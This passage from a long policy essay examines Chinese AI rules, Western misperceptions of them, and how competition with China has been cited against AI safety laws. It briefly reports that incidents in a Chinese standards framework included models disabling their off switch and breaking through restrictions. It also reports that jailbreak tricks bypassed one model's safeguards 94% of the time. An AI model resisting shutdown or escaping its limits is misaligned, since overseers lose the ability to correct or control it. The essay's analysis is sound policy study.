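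Guidance in China can become mandatory in practice, as the recommended standard for testing chatbots has. The CAC could do the same with the framework by adding questions about hacking or deception to its filing tests, and it might not need a new law to do so. The tests would still not cover models that companies never release.

### Agents, companions and ethics

Three other documents from 2026 also deal with more than speech, and they differ in legal force.

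The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued opinions on AI agents on May 8. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, they divide an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. The user always keeps the final say. For example, an agent might be free to sort someone's email but have to ask before it pays a bill.

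These opinions are a policy document and don't bind companies directly. Reuters reported that they "require" developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior by agents. In the translation, that passage appears in an item on improving the tools for building agents, and it sets no deadline or penalty. The opinions provide for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, but under other laws and standards. They rely mostly on companies to assess themselves in office work and entertainment.

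A major standards body has since tried to make the subject more concrete. Its 90-page report identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

**Human-like companions.** The April 2026 measures on services that simulate a friend or lover are binding and took effect in July. The final text is softer than the draft in several respects but stricter about children. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires a parent's consent for users under 14.

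According to an analysis from the University of Cologne, a provider that notices signs of addiction in an adult user must alert them, for instance with a pop-up window, and all adult users get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The chatbot may not keep talking to stop someone from leaving. A service must undergo a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes and once it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

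These measures and Beijing's treatment of self-driving cars count against the idea that it only regulates speech. Chinese carmakers had expected approval for certain autonomous driving systems in 2025 and were preparing for mass production. Regulators slowed the approvals after three students died in a crash that March while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. Beijing will evidently hold back a promising technology when it visibly harms people. No loss-of-control disaster has happened yet, so the example is only weak evidence that regulators would act before the first one.

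Specialists describe the legal force of the 2026 ethics rules differently. Concordia AI calls them regulations, while the lawyer Sarah Zhao calls them guidelines that set a baseline for AI development (Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*). The difference matters because an ethics committee can review research before a product exists. China's 2023 general rules on ethics review already require outside experts to re-examine some sensitive research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger people's safety or health. If the new rules bind companies and committees apply them seriously, they may be the best existing way to reach a model like Heron's. But a committee that the company appoints could approve everything.

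### The law that doesn't exist yet

A comprehensive AI law could make much of this guidance binding, but China has none. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, said on November 3, 2026, that China would speed up work on a "comprehensive" law and on safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. In March, the justice minister had promised faster research on AI legislation, and in July the planning agency had called for faster work.

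Three promises of a law in eight months suggest real interest, but none came with a date or a draft. Scholars have written their own drafts in the meantime. A group based at Nanjing University published the third of these model laws in 2026, and an earlier scholars' draft gained whistleblower protections and a wider role for ethics reviews, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. These drafts indicate what Chinese experts would like, but legislators are free to ignore them. The eventual law may well cover data and industrial policy at length and the most capable models only briefly.

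### How seriously does Beijing take loss of control?

China's top leaders have spoken publicly about keeping AI under control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that one of the country's seven highest officials warned in early 2025 against unchecked global competition in AI. President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control," and repeated the point in Washington in September. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had already called the 2025 framework a "major leap." In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang wrote that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

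Observers disagree about how much weight to give such language. Reuters concludes that the authorities take the risk of AI escaping human oversight seriously enough to plan for it. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use the technology to tear society apart. Geopolitechs likewise observes that the opinions on agents mention loss of control but don't center on catastrophe.

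Geopolitechs also explains why many Chinese experts think American warnings are exaggerated. They argue that an agent could run out of control only if it had unlimited resources and permissions, and that people can cap its computing power, limit its credit, restrict its access and switch it off. The incidents in TC260's own framework are a problem for this argument, because they include models that disabled the off switch and broke through the restrictions. Defenders could answer that the restrictions were badly built and that better ones would hold. Whether they would is an engineering question. A government that expected them to hold would sensibly focus on permissions and quotas and leave training alone, which is roughly what the opinions on agents do.

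Some Chinese officials also see the danger as mainly foreign. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on September 13 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A minister who fears this has reason to want stronger defenses, and perhaps an equally strong Chinese model, but much less reason to slow down Chinese developers.

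I would expect a government ready to restrain its most capable models to say which models, what they must not do and who checks. Xi's remarks contain none of this, and the framework contains parts of it, but only as advice. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, told a Chinese interviewer in October that the framework points in a good direction and now needs to go deeper (澎湃新闻, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026). When Xi and Trump met in Washington, neither side agreed to slow anything down (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026).

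### What companies do by choice

Chinese developers have made some promises that the law doesn't require. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by a government-backed industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their own models for weaknesses by attacking them, and be open about what the models can do. In 2025, Alibaba published a report on its alignment work, attack testing and content screening. The same year, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

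Concordia AI's newsletter reported several more specific steps in the fall of 2026. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a safety department. A staged release slows a company down and may lose it customers, so it is better evidence of restraint than signing a pledge. But a company can abandon staged release as soon as a competitor gets ahead.

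Outside assessments of Chinese developers' safety practices have been mixed at best. In the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D-minus, but low grades were not limited to Chinese companies, since the American companies xAI and Meta also got a D. The grades partly reflect how much a company publishes, which penalizes a developer that tests carefully but discloses little.

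Concordia AI runs its own tests of leading models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

The table sets each danger against the main Chinese instrument that addresses it.

| Danger | Main Chinese instrument | Does it bind companies? |
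|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political speech and other illegal content | Interim Measures and the generative AI filing | Yes, for services open to the public |
| Emotional dependence on AI companions | April 2026 measures | Yes |
| Agents that exceed their permissions | May 2026 opinions; Framework 3.0 | No, though other rules may apply in sensitive sectors |
| Large cyberattacks carried out by AI | Framework 3.0 | No, though hacking itself is illegal |
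| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Content rules cover a public chatbot's answers | Only in part; no limit on what the model knows |
| Deception and loss of human control | Framework 3.0; May 2026 opinions | No |
| AI that improves itself | Framework 3.0 | No |
| Dangerous training or internal use | Framework 3.0's developer guidelines; ethics review | Guidelines no; ethics rules disputed |
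| Military AI | Diplomatic statements | No |

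## What do people in the West believe about Chinese AI rules, and are they right?

Western commentators tend to make one of two mistakes about Chinese AI rules, Sheehan wrote in July 2023. They either dismiss the rules as irrelevant or use them as a political prop, as Schumer did when he called them a wake-up call.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that very intelligent people in the AI industry often said "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended American strategy with a claim about China. The claim was usually that China won't slow down, which is a belief about China's aims. Other claims are about capability, such as how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Chinese regulations can't settle either kind of claim, but they can settle claims about what the rules require. Popular claims about the rules contradict each other. Some people say China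 has no AI rules, while others say its rules are a model for the world.

### No real rules

Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." *Regulatory Markets* (2023) traces the remark to a video by Scale AI, an American data company, and says the idea that China won't regulate is a caricature. Schmidt was nearly right about AI at the time, because the CAC had only just drafted its rules on recommendation algorithms, which didn't take effect until March 2022. But he was badly wrong about technology in general. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) calls 2020 to late 2022 the "Crackdown Era," when the party reasserted its control over technology companies.

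President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests to the government. In late January 2025, just after Trump revoked it, David Sacks complained on X that the order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" The post appears in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. Sacks was mistaken, because Chinese officials were already testing public chatbots before launch, which is a heavier demand than reporting.

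Sacks could reply that "the same" meant reports on powerful models still in training. On that reading he was right, because no Chinese rule required them. He may also have been predicting that Beijing would refuse to match American limits. There is some evidence for this in China's position paper on AI governance, which Abiri notes warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. But most readers of the post probably took it to mean that China does not regulate its AI companies.

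The best-known example is Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told the Financial Times on November 5, 2025, that "China is going to win the AI race." The newspaper's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US*, gave the reasons as lower energy costs and, in the reporter's words, "looser regulations." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* worded this as "fewer regulatory hurdles."

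In his quoted remarks on regulation, Huang was talking about the United States, where he said state rules could result in "50 new regulations." About China, he talked about energy subsidies, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Later that day he softened the forecast, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America." Huang may well think Chinese rules are looser, but anyone who cites him for that view is citing a paraphrase. He also wanted to sell chips to China, a market he valued at $50 billion, and Washington had just kept its ban on exporting Nvidia's best ones there.

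The strongest argument for this belief is the exemption for research and internal use, but the belief has been false as a general statement about Chinese AI since 2022.

### One approval or fifty

Trump described a rather different China in December 2025, when he signed an order against state AI laws. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported his complaint that American companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states," while Chinese companies have a single place to go, the central government. The part about China is again the newspaper's paraphrase. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* quotes him on Chinese politics in general: "China is unified because they have one vote. That's President Xi." Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* quotes him as saying that companies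 need "one source of approval or disapproval."

He was partly right about the national market. If Heron, the fictional company in Hangzhou, completes its filing, it can offer its chatbot throughout mainland China without filing again in each province. But Heron also has to register its algorithm, and it has to deal with a provincial regulator and the police as well as Beijing. Sheehan mentions that some Chinese AI rules are local, including rules on self-driving cars.

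American AI rules are weaker. In December 2025 only four states had laws that set AI rules across the private sector, and those laws mostly limited the collection of personal data and required companies to disclose more. A Chinese company needed the government's permission to launch a chatbot, while an American company didn't need permission from any state.

Trump's account is also hard to reconcile with the one his adviser gave in January. If Chinese companies benefit from having one office that approves their AI, then China does regulate AI.

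### Rules the Party can ignore

Sheehan doesn't name any of the foreign analysts and policymakers who dismiss Chinese rules because the Party can disregard them.

Their view is largely true of the state's own use of AI. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a planned national online identity system would extend the state's control over people's lives. Authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, according to Lawfare. Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China joined a 2025 statement against bias in AI while using algorithms to police its ethnic minorities. The rules on chatbots and news feeds don't prevent this policing because they apply to services for the public.

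When Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about complying with the new rules on companion chatbots. Some had removed their companions from the app stores altogether, she wrote in a Financial Times column that November. Tse (2025) reports in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that regulators had already removed more than 3,500 noncompliant AI products by June 2025.

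A company wouldn't withdraw a product to comply with a rule that had no force. The Party's freedom to reinterpret its rules probably makes companies more careful, because they can't expect to beat the regulator in court by citing a rule's wording.

### Only censorship

Samm Sacks often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She thinks this is wrong but agrees that control of information is central to the Chinese system. In September 2026 China's minister of state security described AI as a tool of "cognitive war" against the country's political institutions.

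The best evidence for the belief comes from China Media Project (2025), which examined sample test questions that a key drafter of the national standard helped write. The questions check whether a model treats human rights advocacy as something that can threaten state power, and academic research or public art as something that can count as terrorism and extremism. So a question about terrorism, which looks like an ordinary safety category, can be a political test.

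The effects of China's AI rules also reach users in other countries. Wang describes a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model, that repeats Beijing's preferred views of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government.

But the rules cover much that has nothing to do with the Party's image. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts the risks named in government regulations and company policies into one common list, and 20 of its categories appear in the Interim Measures alone. One risk that China names is the misuse of a person's image. Listing risks is easy, though, and officials may enforce the political parts much more strictly than the rest.

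Court decisions are better evidence, because the losing side has to pay. Samm Sacks reports that courts around the country have sided with people who lost their jobs to AI. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage, in cases ranging from self-driving cars to price discrimination. Sacks adds that the Party responds to public anger partly to stay in power, as when taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars. That may be the motive, but compensating people injured by AI systems is still different from censorship.

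The belief is partly true. Before a chatbot launches, officials test mainly for political content, but Chinese law also holds AI companies responsible for much else.

### Crippled by censorship

Some Western specialists expected China's AI rules to do more damage than they did. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, June 2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Americans needn't fear regulating AI, because China was in no position to surge ahead. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

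They expected several burdens to hold China back. Its companies needed American chips and relied heavily on research published abroad, and the economy was slowing. Developers also had to censor their models. One Chinese CEO joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because that would include eight and nine, and 89 recalls the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Developers had only crude ways to keep a model off forbidden topics, so making a chatbot safer also made it less useful.

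The forecast of a years-long gap proved wrong within two years, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Many other people had made the same mistake. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on an internet forum whose members value careful forecasting, includes an appendix of failed predictions.

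The essay was mistaken partly because it came out a month or so before the final rules. It treated the CAC's April 2023 draft as a serious threat to developers, but the final version was looser. The Carnegie history of Chinese AI policy places the change in a "Catch-Up Era," from 2022 to early 2025, when Beijing loosened restrictions to help the economy. The essay did warn that China's prospects in AI might improve, but it didn't foresee that regulators would help improve them.

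The essay also compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. It presented this as a weakness, but a cyclist in a slipstream can stay very close to the leaders. Wang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to extract huge numbers of answers from its models and speed up their own development. If so, China still depended on American work, as the essay had said, but that dependence no longer kept it years behind.

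The forecast was reasonable at the time. Sheehan recalls that in mid-2023 China's best models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen. The rules also delayed launches. The forecast was wrong, but it was not a misperception by the definition used here. Repeating it after DeepSeek's release would have been a misperception.

Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that America could safely regulate AI because China was far behind. Three years later, Sheehan also concluded that it could, but on the grounds that China had caught up under heavier rules. Both arguments may be sound, but a skeptic could fairly point out that the advice stayed the same even though China's position had changed.

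### The new leader in AI safety

The latest belief is that China has taken over as the responsible power in AI. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a New York Magazine feature on that summer's AI conference in Shanghai, says China seems to be becoming the "default steward" of the technology. An American policy scholar at the conference, who asked not to be named, told the magazine, "We've completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China."

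Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, makes the milder claim that China already has much of what American executives now ask for, including evaluation, filing and government oversight. She admits that Chinese procedures are not identical to Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies, but thinks they perform some of the same functions.

The belief has decent support. China wrote binding AI rules before anyone else, and Xi announced a 29-country body on AI governance at the Shanghai conference. Samm Sacks also points to a September 2026 report on frontier risks, linked to the CAC, that could easily pass for an American or European safety memo. It covers attacks on power grids and hospitals as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and calls for assessments before deployment.

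But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the official documents on catastrophic risk are nonbinding. These documents include the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Carr lists as Beijing's latest set of measures. The comparison with Amodei's evaluators is also generous, because people working inside a company could examine a model long before its release. The New York Magazine feature itself calls China's rules inadequate on frontier risks.

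China's diplomacy has been mixed as well. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans came prepared to discuss frontier risks, but the Chinese steered the conversation to export controls. That September in Seoul, China refused to endorse a plan for ethical military AI. Neither China nor the United States joined another declaration in Spain in early 2026.

Many people in Beijing doubt that AI could escape human control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines officials responding to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. The industry hasn't been noticeably more cautious. Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that it was becoming harder for Chinese AI companies to treat safety as a minor issue, which implies they had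 been doing so. US government researchers found that common tricks for bypassing safeguards got harmful answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. The model dates from 2025 and the testers work for a rival government, but the difference is very large.

Some of China's reputation for responsible AI regulation comes from the contrast with Washington. The analyst Sam Bresnick told Fortune (2026) that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" to AI regulation helps China present itself as the responsible actor. China can look more careful by comparison even if it has not tightened its own rules.

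China leads in the number of binding AI rules and the amount of work they require from companies. People who call China the leader in AI safety are usually describing this regulation or speeches by Chinese officials.

| Belief | Who holds it | Best case for it | What the rules show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has no real AI rules | Eric Schmidt (2021), David Sacks (2025); Jensen Huang (2025) only in paraphrase | Training and internal use are nearly unregulated | Binding rules since 2022; officials test public chatbots before launch | False |
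| Chinese companies need only one approval | Donald Trump (2025), in paraphrase | One filing is valid nationwide | Two procedures or more, with several agencies | Partly true |
| The Party can ignore its own rules | Unnamed foreign analysts, according to Sheehan | Officials silence critics of state surveillance | Companies delay or withdraw products to comply | True of something else: the state's own conduct |
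| The rules are only censorship | Western commentators, according to Samm Sacks | Even "terrorism" questions can be political | Duties on discrimination, labeling and companion chatbots too | Partly true |
| Censorship will cripple Chinese AI | Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in a milder form | Early rules delayed launches | The final rules were looser than the draft | False so far |
| China leads the world in AI safety | A scholar in New York Magazine (2026); Carr, in a milder form | First binding AI rules; detailed official warnings | Guidance on the gravest dangers is voluntary | True of something else: the amount of binding regulation |

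### Beliefs about aims and capability

Much of the American argument about China has nothing to do with its regulations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety rules in which the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. That is a belief about what China wants, and it could be true or false however strictly China regulates AI.

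Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing was not racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental tasks. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close, that the government was focused on getting factories and offices to use AI, and that there was no sign of a giant state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. They also complained that American policymakers were hearing that China had little intention to regulate AI, so this belief often accompanies the belief that China is racing toward AGI.

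Their account of China's aims may be out of date. By September 2026, China's own standards committee was writing that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. A government that believes this has more reason both to want the most powerful models and to fear them, and we can't tell from China's rules which reason will weigh more.

Beliefs about capability are easier to check, though people measure it in different ways. In June 2026 David Sacks said that America was "only six to nine months ahead," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The Asia Society's estimate is much shorter, at two to three months, but both put America ahead.

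Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 36% named China as the more advanced country in developing AI and 12% named the United States. Another 18% called the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People who use chatbots were somewhat more likely than those who don't to name the United States (16%), but equally likely to name China. Pew didn't define "more advanced," so some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories.

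The evidence that mistaken beliefs about Chinese AI rules are widespread comes mainly from people like Samm Sacks and Tse, who report what they keep hearing in policy and technology circles. Pew's survey did not measure beliefs about those rules. A pollster could ask whether a Chinese company may launch a chatbot without telling the government. A large share of Americans would probably say they don't know, since a third aren't sure which country is ahead.

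## How has competition with China been used against AI safety rules at home?

American companies and politicians have cited competition with China in most major fights over technology rules since 2018. They usually had other objections too, and they lost some of those fights. Most warned about China's strength, and few mentioned Chinese rules.

### Facebook and face recognition

In April 2018, Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had secretly collected data on 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legal changes would prevent a repeat. According to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, Zuckerberg agreed that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he wanted American companies to stay free to develop such features. Otherwise, he warned, they would lose ground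 to companies in China and elsewhere that operate under "different regimes."

Zuckerberg presumably meant looser regimes, so he was making a vague claim about Chinese restraint, and it was half right. China had three billion-dollar companies devoted to face recognition, and its government openly used the technology for surveillance. But on the day of the hearing, the founder of the Chinese news app Jinri Toutiao apologized for neglecting "core socialist values" and promised to expand his team of censors from 6,000 people to 10,000, which nobody in the Senate was asking Facebook to do.

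Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which a press photographer captured, also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. His deputy Sheryl Sandberg said in 2019 that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, points out that Beijing then toughened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021, twelve former American security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

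President Biden rejected the argument that year in his executive order on competition, which called for answering foreign monopolies with more competition at home rather than tolerance of domestic monopolies. Congress passed neither the antitrust bills nor a general privacy law. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce had cited a "global race with China" in opposing the 2022 privacy bill, but some Californians also opposed it because they didn't want it to override their state's stronger law.

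### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first American proposal to make companies test powerful AI models before release. The 2024 California bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have had to write a safety plan and make sure they could shut the model down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe.

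The AI news outlet Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to contact their representatives, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The slogan leaves out how China regulates its own developers, who by then had been submitting their chatbots to the CAC, the country's internet regulator, for about a year.

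Opponents had many other reasons. People who publish open models feared liability for what others might do with them, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle AI safety rules. Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 on the grounds that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. The China campaign may have added to the pressure on him, but his stated reason did not depend on competition with China.

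A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the safety plans but left out the outside audits. Warnings about China were no less common by then, so they evidently couldn't stop a milder bill.

### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The same month Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a hearing on "winning the AI race." He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Cruz used Europe as his example of overregulation and mentioned China only as a competitor, although Chinese companies had to pass official tests that American companies did not.

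The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general didn't want to give up the power to regulate, and senators worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. His reported complaint that Americans might need fifty approvals where Chinese companies need one was at least about Chinese regulation, but it made China sound well organized rather than unrestrained. The order could not repeal any state law. New York's governor signed a safety law for the largest developers that same month, and SB 53 took effect on January 1.

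### The European delay

The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act for the sake of competitiveness. The delayed rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. From August 2026, companies would have had to document these systems, check the data behind them and make sure a person could step in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

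China was mostly a minor concern in Europe. The Commission's AI plan of April 2025, which Abiri cites, aims to make Europe a global leader, and Mario Draghi's influential 2024 report on the European economy compared it with both America and China. These arguments about capability would have worked nearly as well if the United States had been the only competitor. Companies also complained that the technical standards they needed to comply weren't ready. Vice President JD Vance had added some pressure in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

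Abiri draws on the law professor Anu Bradford to dispute the economic case for the delay. Bradford grants that digital rules impose some costs on European companies, especially small ones, but blames the gap with America mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. If so, the delay won't close much of the gap. The Commission also left in place the act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so the delay wasn't a retreat on frontier safety.

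### Ninety days become thirty

The order that Trump cancelled in May 2026 would have invited companies to let the government test powerful new models for ninety days before release. Sheehan says it was meant to reduce the cybersecurity risks from models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Trump explained the cancellation by referring to America's lead over China and everybody else, and said nothing about whether Chinese companies face tests. David Sacks's warning about a creeping licensing system and Trump's reported dislike of regulation also favored cancelling the order.

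The version he signed on June 2 cut the window to thirty days. If the China argument was decisive, it saved American companies at most sixty days per model. Both versions were voluntary, so a company that would have declined the tests anyway saved no time.

### Trump's answer to the call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, though he didn't propose a particular bill. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and he wanted safety measures to catch up first. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Amodei had used a form of the race argument himself in 2023, when, Abiri notes, he told Congress that a pause in American development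 would only hand power to adversaries.

Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep America's lead. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he went further on Monday, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and blaming a conspiracy for the opposition to AI and data centers. He claimed that only China was pleased. Again, he was talking about who would benefit, and he said nothing about what Beijing requires of its own developers.

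Trump also compared the AI warnings to those about climate change, which he calls a hoax as well, and found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. So he was willing to hold back a leading American developer during the race, provided that he made the decision.

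Others in Washington were less dismissive. House Speaker Mike Johnson told interviewers that AI needed some guardrails but that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat, Superville and Tang reported. Sacks's answer to the CEOs did not rely on China. He said that if they thought superintelligence was dangerous, they could agree not to build it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Congress was divided and that some of Trump's allies considered the warnings self-serving. European governments also said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

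About two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised protections against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

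Trump evidently thought that American companies could undergo audits and still stay ahead. But the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump was also still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He still used the race argument against nearly everything except promises that companies could withdraw.

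### What the opponents claimed about China

| When | What opponents resisted | What they said about China | Anything about Chinese rules? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Limits on face recognition | Americans would fall behind competitors under "different regimes" | Yes, vaguely | Congress passed no general privacy law |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | China would take the lead | No | Newsom vetoed it for other stated reasons |
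| May to July 2025 | State AI laws, through Congress | America would lose the race | No | The Senate rejected the moratorium |
| November 2025 | The EU's high-risk rules | Europe must compete with America and China | No | Europe delayed the rules |
| December 2025 | State AI laws, by executive order | Chinese companies need only one approval | Yes | Trump signed the order; SB 53 took effect anyway |
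| May 2026 | Voluntary testing of new models | America leads China and must keep its lead | No | Trump signed a thirty-day version |
| September 2026 | Amodei's call to slow down | Only China would be happy | No | No slowdown; a voluntary accord |

Explicit statements about Chinese rules were rare. Apart from the two in the table, the clearest are Sandberg's remark about breakups and Sacks's post about Biden's executive order. But the other arguments assume that China would not slow down as much as America, because if it did, an American rule would not change who was ahead. The speakers could leave this assumption unstated because their listeners already shared it, which also made it hard to correct.

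### Who pays for the message

The Transformer investigation looks at who promotes the story of a race with China and what they gain from it. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim.

Much of the evidence comes from companies' public statements and spending. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race, and its CEO argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies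 that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. An official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the center where the author is a resident journalist. The foundation works on global catastrophic risks and has funded a great deal of AI safety research, so its grantees may be quick to think the worst of people who campaign against safety rules. But the article also describes how researchers at institutions the foundation funded helped shape Biden's policy of keeping advanced chips from China, which rested on its own story about a race.

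The ads, websites and comments are easy to check and leave little doubt that companies use the race argument when it suits them, though some of the people making it sincerely believe it, according to Transformer. It is harder to tell whether the argument changes decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in a year when companies were promoting the argument heavily. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by selling chips to the world.

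### Mutually assured deregulation

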